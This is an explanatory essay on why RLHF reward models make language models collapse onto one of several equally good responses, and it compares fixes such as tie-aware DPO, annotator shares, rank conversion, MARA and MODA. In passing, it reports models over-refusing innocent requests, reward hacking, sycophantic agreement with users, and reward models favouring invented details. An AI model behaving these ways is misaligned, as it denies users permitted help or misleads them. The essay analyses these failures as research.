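A model that gives the same reply 999 times in 1,000 is easier to test than one that gives a thousand different replies, because a tester who reads ten of its replies has probably seen nearly all of its usual behaviour. Random variation may also be undesirable in some products, and Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example.

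In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about language models that predict what people would write. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that people write, but does less to stop it from giving some probability to text that nobody would write. Training on human approval does the reverse. They suggest that mode collapse might therefore be desirable for safety, since a model that often writes things no human would say could be a serious problem for someone relying on its predictions.

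This is a good reason to remove responses that no person would write, but it doesn't justify choosing between two that people do write. Hubinger and colleagues compare training on approval to minimising KL(M ‖ H), the divergence of the model's distribution M from the human distribution H. Suppose people write A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that always writes A has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, while one that matches the human split has a divergence of zero, even though both write only responses that people write.

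Giving a narrow range of responses to one prompt also doesn't make a model predictable on the next, because score gaps can favour different metaphors on different prompts. Hubinger and colleagues treat mode collapse as a warning sign because it departs from what the theory of penalised training predicts and might accompany more troubling departures. They also mention that a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests, which is predictable but not useful.

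### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect different views. Each requires something different from a reward model.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. For advice on a disputed question, the reward model should score a response that explains both views above one that explains only one. The two one-sided responses needn't score equally. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with this aim, because longer answers often include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce pluralistic answers directly. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can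 create false balance between a well-supported view and a weak one. Sorensen and colleagues also say that people prefer assertive answers, which could work against Overton pluralism.

Steerable pluralism means adapting to a perspective that the user or the context specifies, so scoring the two responses equally would be a mistake here. The reward model should score a weaver metaphor higher for a user who is tired of river metaphors, and a river metaphor higher for a user who asks for one. This is how an assistant would reach a value of 1 in the example above.

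Adapting to a user's taste is different from agreeing with their mistake, though reward models often favour both. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that training on human feedback can produce flattering agreement that deprives a user of other views. A reward model should therefore consider a user's stated taste when comparing metaphors, but it should not favour a false claim because the user believes it.

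Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. It suits simulated surveys, where 60% of the simulated respondents should choose A if 60% of people do. The score gap that produces this result depends on the reference model and on β. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

r_A − r_B = β · ln(target odds of A / reference odds of A).

If the reference model already writes A 60% of the time, the gap should be zero. If it writes A 80% of the time and β = 0.1, the gap should be −0.10, so the reward model has to score A slightly lower even though it is the more popular answer. A reward model that accurately reflects people's preferences would instead score A 0.41 higher and make it even more common. Developers also have to choose whose answers to match, and for many open-ended requests nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

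### Harmless, debatable and wrong gaps

A score gap between two responses is harmless when each user wants one answer, the assistant knows nothing about their taste, and the higher-scoring response has the higher average value. Even if training makes the assistant give that response almost every time, the gap does little damage as long as people who prefer the other response lose little and can get it by asking.

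The same gap becomes debatable if one group loses every time, if a text loses value when many people use it, or if the majority has a mild preference and the minority a strong one. More accurate comparisons won't settle these cases, because developers also have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

A score gap is clearly wrong if it rewards a feature that people dislike or don't care about at the expense of something they value. It is also wrong if it overrides the user's stated preference, or makes one result dominate when the user asked for a random choice. Even a gap in the right direction can be wrong if it is too large. If a reward model gives lists an advantage of 2.0 when only 55% of people prefer them, a list can outscore a prose answer whose content 80% of people prefer, because an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of only 1.39.

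## What would keep equally good responses in use?

A trained model may use river metaphors more often than equally good weaver metaphors because the reward model wrongly scores rivers higher, or because the reference model writes rivers four times as often. Correcting the scores fixes only the first cause, because equal scores leave the reference model's odds unchanged. Other methods leave the scores alone and change how training uses them, which can bring weavers back even though the reward model still scores rivers higher.

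### Letting annotators call a tie

Developers could start by keeping the ties that they usually throw away. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties a probability of their own. The first, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people don't notice a difference in quality below some threshold α. If g is the score gap r_A − r_B, then

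P(A preferred) = σ(g − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−g − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Take the two birthday messages that 60 people in 100 called equal, while 30 preferred A and 10 preferred B. Solving the two equations gives α = 1.52 and a gap of 0.67. Without the ties the gap was 1.10, and with each tie counted as half a vote for each message it was 0.41.

In the second extension, by Davidson, the probability of a tie is 2ν·√(P(A preferred)·P(B preferred)), where ν controls how common ties are. The odds among people with a preference are then e^g, so if a developer fits ν to the birthday votes alone, the gap is ln 3, or 1.10, the same as without the ties. Ties affect the gap only because all pairs share the same ν, so a pair with unusually many ties needs a smaller gap. Chen and colleagues set α = ln 3 and ν = 1 by assuming that equally good responses tie half the time, rather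 than estimating either parameter. With these settings, the birthday votes give gaps of 0.50 under Rao–Kupper and 0.81 under Davidson.

Tie labels help most when each pair has only one label. A single label preferring A keeps pushing the score gap up, but a single tie label pulls the gap towards zero from either side and stops there. With the settings above and a gap of 2, a tie label pulls the gap towards zero about three times as strongly under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson.

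Chen and colleagues tested both versions in direct preference optimisation (DPO). For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, the translations got worse. The tie-aware versions avoided this loss, and adding ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model, as equal scores should. But staying close to the reference model doesn't guarantee varied output, and the translations were tied only according to the metric.

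Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what happens when people can't call a tie, assuming that those who see no difference choose at random. The 60 undecided readers of the birthday messages would then split 30 to 30, for a total vote of 60 to 40 and a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41 instead of 0.67. Forcing people to choose would therefore shrink real gaps and leave true ties at zero.

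If we assume that readers with no preference choose at random, we miss what may be the best reason to allow ties. Suppose 100 readers find two metaphors equally good, but 60 of them pick the more familiar one when they have to choose. The forced labels produce a gap of 0.41 that reflects nobody's considered preference, while 100 tie labels produce a gap of zero. Liu and colleagues also offer a correction for existing datasets without ties, but it applies the same formula to every gap, so the more familiar metaphor would still score higher.

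One example shows how differently a single reward model can score two responses that are nearly tied on average. Someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two replies are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Ten reward models from an earlier study scored these 0.003 apart on average, but the gap had a standard deviation of 0.22 across the models. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.22 makes one of two responses that started out equally likely nine times as likely as the other.

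Since few human datasets include ties, Liu and colleagues used two language models to label ties in more than 160,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, so what counted as a tie depended heavily on the labeller. With a language model as the judge, tie-aware DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. The lead was clearest when all the pairs were ties, but this is an easy test because ordinary DPO is then trained only on doubtful labels.

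### Learning from shares of annotators

A tie label records indifference. If half of all readers love the terse explanation and the other half love the detailed one, few of them will call it a tie. A reward model can learn from such a pair if several people label it and the training target is the share p who prefer A:

loss = −p·ln σ(g) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−g).

This loss is lowest when the predicted share equals p, so an even split gives a score gap of zero. Measuring the share precisely is expensive because it takes many annotators. The standard error of a 50% share is 29 percentage points with three annotators and still 10 with 25. The shares also reflect any taste the annotators have in common, such as a preference for familiar wording.

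Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, call labels from several annotators the gold standard but consider them too expensive for existing datasets. As a substitute, they asked Llama 3 70B to choose between the two responses in each training pair ten times, with some randomness. If k of the ten choices go to the first response, the margin is

m = |k − 5| / 5,

which is 0 for a five-to-five split and 1 for a unanimous choice. They then trained a reward model with the loss −ln σ(g − m), where g is the gap in favour of the response that the human annotator chose.

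The researchers tested it on 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged their estimates.

| Type of prompt | Average error, ordinary training | Average error with margins | Correlation, ordinary training | Correlation with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers (106 pairs) | 26 points | 23 points | 0.57 | 0.63 |
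| One correct answer (44 pairs) | 16 points | 16 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The errors are the differences, in percentage points, between the predicted and estimated shares of people. Compared with the Infinity-Chat correlations, they are more direct evidence that a reward model can predict a clear winner where people would be divided. Some of the difference in error between the two rows may be unavoidable, because random error has a larger effect near an even split than near 100%. In the paper's results, predictions correlate with preferences about as strongly for pairs of paraphrases as for other pairs, and the error is smaller, although the paper says the correlation for paraphrases is weak.

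The formula suggests why the margin has only a modest effect. The margin makes training push harder on unanimous pairs, but when the ten choices split evenly, m is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one for a single label, which keeps pushing the gap up instead of stopping at zero. The margin also ignores which response won. If all ten of Llama's choices went to the response that the human annotator rejected, m would still be 1, and training would push harder for the human's choice. Ten samples from one language model also measure that model's uncertainty, which may differ from disagreement among people.

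### Scores with a spread, and pairs that differ in one feature

A probabilistic reward model, like the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, gives each response a distribution instead of a single score. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that a reader prefers A is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

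where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Two explanations with the same mean come out at 50:50, but a large s indicates that readers are divided and a small one that they don't much care.

A reward model can infer the spread only from many comparisons, in which a divisive response sometimes loses to a mediocre one and sometimes beats an excellent one. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, and if the developer uses the mean, the policy trains on much the same kind of score as before. The spread helps only if something else uses it, such as a rule that the assistant should ask which style the user wants.

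Counterfactual pairs can help remove a systematic preference as well as measure it. In the earlier example, only the good responses had headings, so the data couldn't show how to divide the weight between quality and headings. If we add pairs that have the same quality but differ in headings, and label them as ties, any weight on headings increases the loss on those pairs. The best fit then moves to 2.20 for quality and zero for headings.

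This works only for features that somebody has thought to test, and only if the tie labels are correct. Most people prefer lists in some contexts, so labelling all list-and-prose pairs as ties would erase a real preference. Developers can also overcorrect, as seems to have happened with the newer reward models that penalise padded maths answers.

### Converting scores to ranks

Another option is to keep the reward model and change how training reads its scores. A lead of 1 is large on a prompt whose responses all score within 0.5 of the average, and small on one whose responses vary by 10, but training usually applies the same β to both. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, and count equal scores as half a win:

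converted score = P(lower reference score) + ½·P(equal reference score).

If no two responses score exactly the same, the converted scores provably have the same distribution regardless of the reward model and reference model. Adjusting the converted scores for how developers will use the policy, such as best-of-n, improved win rates against the original model by up to 3 to 8% when both models used the same procedure to choose a response. The conversion also reportedly reduced reward hacking, in which a policy's score rises without the policy getting better.

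However, ranks don't restore ties. Suppose the reference model writes rivers and weavers equally often, all rivers share one score, and all weavers share a score 0.01 lower. A river beats the weavers and ties with the other rivers, so its rank is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while a weaver's is 0.25. Ranking has widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes rivers 52.5% of the time with the original scores and 99.3% of the time with the ranks.

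If scores vary a lot within each type, a lead of 0.01 barely changes the average rank, so it does little harm. Ranks also limit the damage from large gaps, because no two converted scores can differ by more than 1. A developer could round the scores before ranking them so that similar scores tie. But the developer would have to decide how much to round, and two similar scores could still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

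### MARA: levelling everything above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target that training aims for. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from their formula for the optimal policy and takes four steps:

1. Sample responses from the policy and score them.
2. Choose a threshold τ, and treat every response that scores at least τ as good.
3. Among the good responses, choose as the anchor z the one that the reference model considers most probable.
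4. Give every good response y the new reward r(z) + β·ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The new reward raises the scores of good responses that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose the reference model can write only three responses, a river metaphor (40%), a weaver metaphor (10%) and a poor one (50%), which score 2.41, 2.00 and 0. At β = 0.1, the ordinary objective makes the river about 240 times as likely as the weaver. With a threshold of 1, the river becomes the anchor and keeps its score of 2.41, while the weaver gets 2.41 + 0.1·ln 4 = 2.55. The optimal policy now writes each metaphor about half the time, without the false preference for the river or the reference model's imbalance.

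However, the method equalizes the probabilities of exact texts, and real types of response include many texts. If 1,000 acceptable wordings use a river and 10 use a weaver, a target that gives all 1,010 the same probability will still use a river 99% of the time. The compensation also grows with length, because longer texts are less probable. If every token has a probability of one half, a good response of 120 tokens gets 1.39 more compensation than one of 100 tokens at β = 0.1.

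In the experiment with random 1s and 2s, ordinary training nearly always settled on one answer, but many MARA runs ended close to an even mix without becoming less accurate. On chat prompts, the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. The table compares MARA with RLOO, the ordinary algorithm it builds on.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Variety in meaning | Score from a second reward model |
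|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say MARA improves diversity without reducing quality. The number of distinct answers supports this for the forward penalty, although the standard errors are about 0.25. Variety in meaning was no higher than with RLOO and lower than in the starting model. The evidence on quality is also weak, because scores from the second reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, correlated only weakly with people's preferences on the Infinity-Chat pairs.

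*Beyond Mode Collapse* also changes the training target to a distribution over each group of sampled responses. It attributes the collapse to the direction of the divergence that training minimises, a factor that GX-Chen and colleagues consider less important.

### Inverse probability scaling

To counter the advantage that common outcomes have during training, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If a group has six rivers and two weavers that all receive a reward of 1, each river's reward becomes 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 and each weaver's becomes 1 / 0.25 = 4. Both types then have a total reward of 8, so rivers no longer gain from being common.

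When rewards are unequal, training without a penalty settles where each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 2.41 and 2.00, rivers would make up 55% of the metaphors, so a false preference would persist but have a much smaller effect than under the ordinary objective. But the result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to both scores lowers the share of rivers to 51%, and subtracting 1.9 raises it to 84%. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the method doesn't suit them directly. If a developer used e^r as the reward, any added constant would cancel, and a gap of 0.41 would produce a 60:40 split, the same as people's preferences.

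The method also needs outcomes that it can count, so someone has to decide which responses count as the same outcome, such as two metaphors that both use a river. If all eight responses in a group use different words and the program treats each as a separate outcome, every reward is multiplied by eight and their relative sizes stay the same. HypoSpace avoids this difficulty because a program can list all the valid solutions to each puzzle. The method's large gains over GRPO on HypoSpace depended on the settings. With the best limit on how much a rare outcome's reward could grow, the model found 44% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect puzzles with groups of 16 but only 26% with groups of 32.

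Both research teams also trained models to propose drug molecules, so their baselines can be compared. On the harder of two tasks, Sinha and colleagues report that the standard method, REINVENT, found one molecule above a reward of 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of this task, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 such molecules. The setups must differ, and a weak baseline may explain part of Sinha and colleagues' large gain. MARA's gain on the same task was small. It found 5,635 molecules in 10,000 evaluations, compared with REINVENT's 5,433. On the easier task, MARA found more molecules than REINVENT, but they didn't fall into a larger number of structurally different groups.

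### Rewarding difference within a group

A third approach rewards responses directly for differing from others in their group. DARLING, a 2025 method from Li and colleagues, multiplies a response's quality by a measure of how much it differs. Suppose this measure is the share of the other responses that have a different meaning, and that rivers have a quality of 0.6 and weavers 0.5. In a group of six rivers and two weavers, each river gets 0.6 × 2/7 = 0.17 and each weaver 0.5 × 6/7 = 0.43, so training favours weavers. In a large group, the two types get the same reward once rivers make up 0.6 / 1.1 = 55% of responses, so the reward for being different offsets most of the preference for rivers.

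DivPO, also from 2025, builds preference pairs for DPO in which the preferred response is rare and high-quality and the rejected response is common and low-quality. Because the rejected response is always poor, DivPO never trains the policy to favour one good response over another. But a false preference can still affect which responses count as good.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which trains one model to play six numbered roles. The instruction is just "You are role 1", and so on, and each role answers the same prompt. The reward has four parts:

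- **Quality.** A reward model scores each response, and a curve flattens the scores well above a threshold, so extra points there add little.
- **A gate.** Only responses at or above the threshold earn anything for being different.
- **Difference.** Each response that passes earns more the further its meaning is from the most similar other response.
- **Penalties.** The model loses reward for excessive length, for switching language and for mentioning its role.

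Each prompt has its own threshold. Before training, the original model writes five responses to the prompt. The threshold is their lowest score plus α times the difference between their highest and average scores, where α here is a setting the developer chooses. If the five score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2. Four of the original responses would pass, so in this case the threshold excludes only responses worse than the original model's usual ones.

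The paper compares MODA with its own runs of the other two methods, and all three start from Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off. The diversity figures are average distances in meaning between responses to the same prompt. NoveltyBench tests how varied a model's answers are.

| Model | Diversity on Infinity-Chat | Diversity on NoveltyBench | Quality on NoveltyBench | Accuracy on seven general tests |
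|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 0.281 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 | 73.2% |

With reasoning turned on, MODA's diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Quality also fell from 4.14 to 2.70 when the researchers applied MODA to another model, GLM-4-9B. The accuracy figures come from ordinary use without roles, so they are evidence that the model kept its general abilities but provide little information about its varied answers. The diversity figures may overstate MODA's gains because training rewarded almost the same kind of distance that they measure. A separately trained measure of difference rose much less on Infinity-Chat, from 0.400 to 0.472.

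In the published examples, MODA gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with about 18 for the original model. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named it and five others, but four of the six were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The answers differ, but they seem to come from a narrow range, and a reader might question whether all of them belong on such a list.

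### Removing a preference or outweighing it

The table compares what each method does when a reward model scores one of two good responses higher for no good reason.

| Method | The false preference | Sense of "equally good" | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie labels | Shrinks or disappears if annotators call such pairs ties | Indifference | Annotators, and whoever sets the tie parameter |
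| Annotator shares | Disappears if votes split evenly | Indifference or an even split | Nobody, but the choice of annotators matters |
| Counterfactual pairs | Disappears for the chosen feature | Indifference to that feature | Whoever chooses and labels the pairs |
| Ranks | Stays, and can grow | None | Nobody |
| MARA | Has no effect above the threshold | Meeting a standard | The developer |
| Inverse probability scaling | Stays, with less effect | Equal rewards | Whoever decides which responses count as the same |
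| DARLING | Stays, with less effect | Similar quality scores | Whoever defines a difference in meaning |
| DivPO | Has no direct effect above the threshold | Meeting a standard | The developer |
| MODA | Stays, but flattened above the threshold | Meeting a standard | The developer, using the original model's scores |

Methods that ignore score differences between responses above a threshold also ignore real preferences between those responses. In the earlier example with answers A and B, an even mix serves users slightly worse than always giving A if they see one answer, but better if they see two. MODA's roles have an advantage here because a developer can leave them out when a user wants a single answer.

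A biased reward model can still reduce variety through the threshold. Suppose rivers and weavers are equally common and equally good, and the scores of each type have a standard deviation of 1, but rivers score 0.41 higher on average. If the top 20% of responses pass, only 36% of those that pass are weavers. If the top 80% pass, 46% are. A looser threshold therefore protects variety better but admits weaker responses. If scores vary very little within each type, a strict threshold could exclude weavers completely, and rewarding difference among the passing responses would not bring them back.

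The same bias can also let in the wrong responses. MODA's reward model is closely related to the Skywork model that gives higher scores to bold type, triple spaces and invented details. If it has the same bias, invented details could lift a poor response over the threshold. Two answers with different invented details would differ in meaning, so MODA could reward them for both apparent quality and variety. MARA counts even two versions of one metaphor as separate texts if they differ only in spacing. Developers could check for both kinds of error by having people judge samples from just above and just below the threshold, without seeing the scores.
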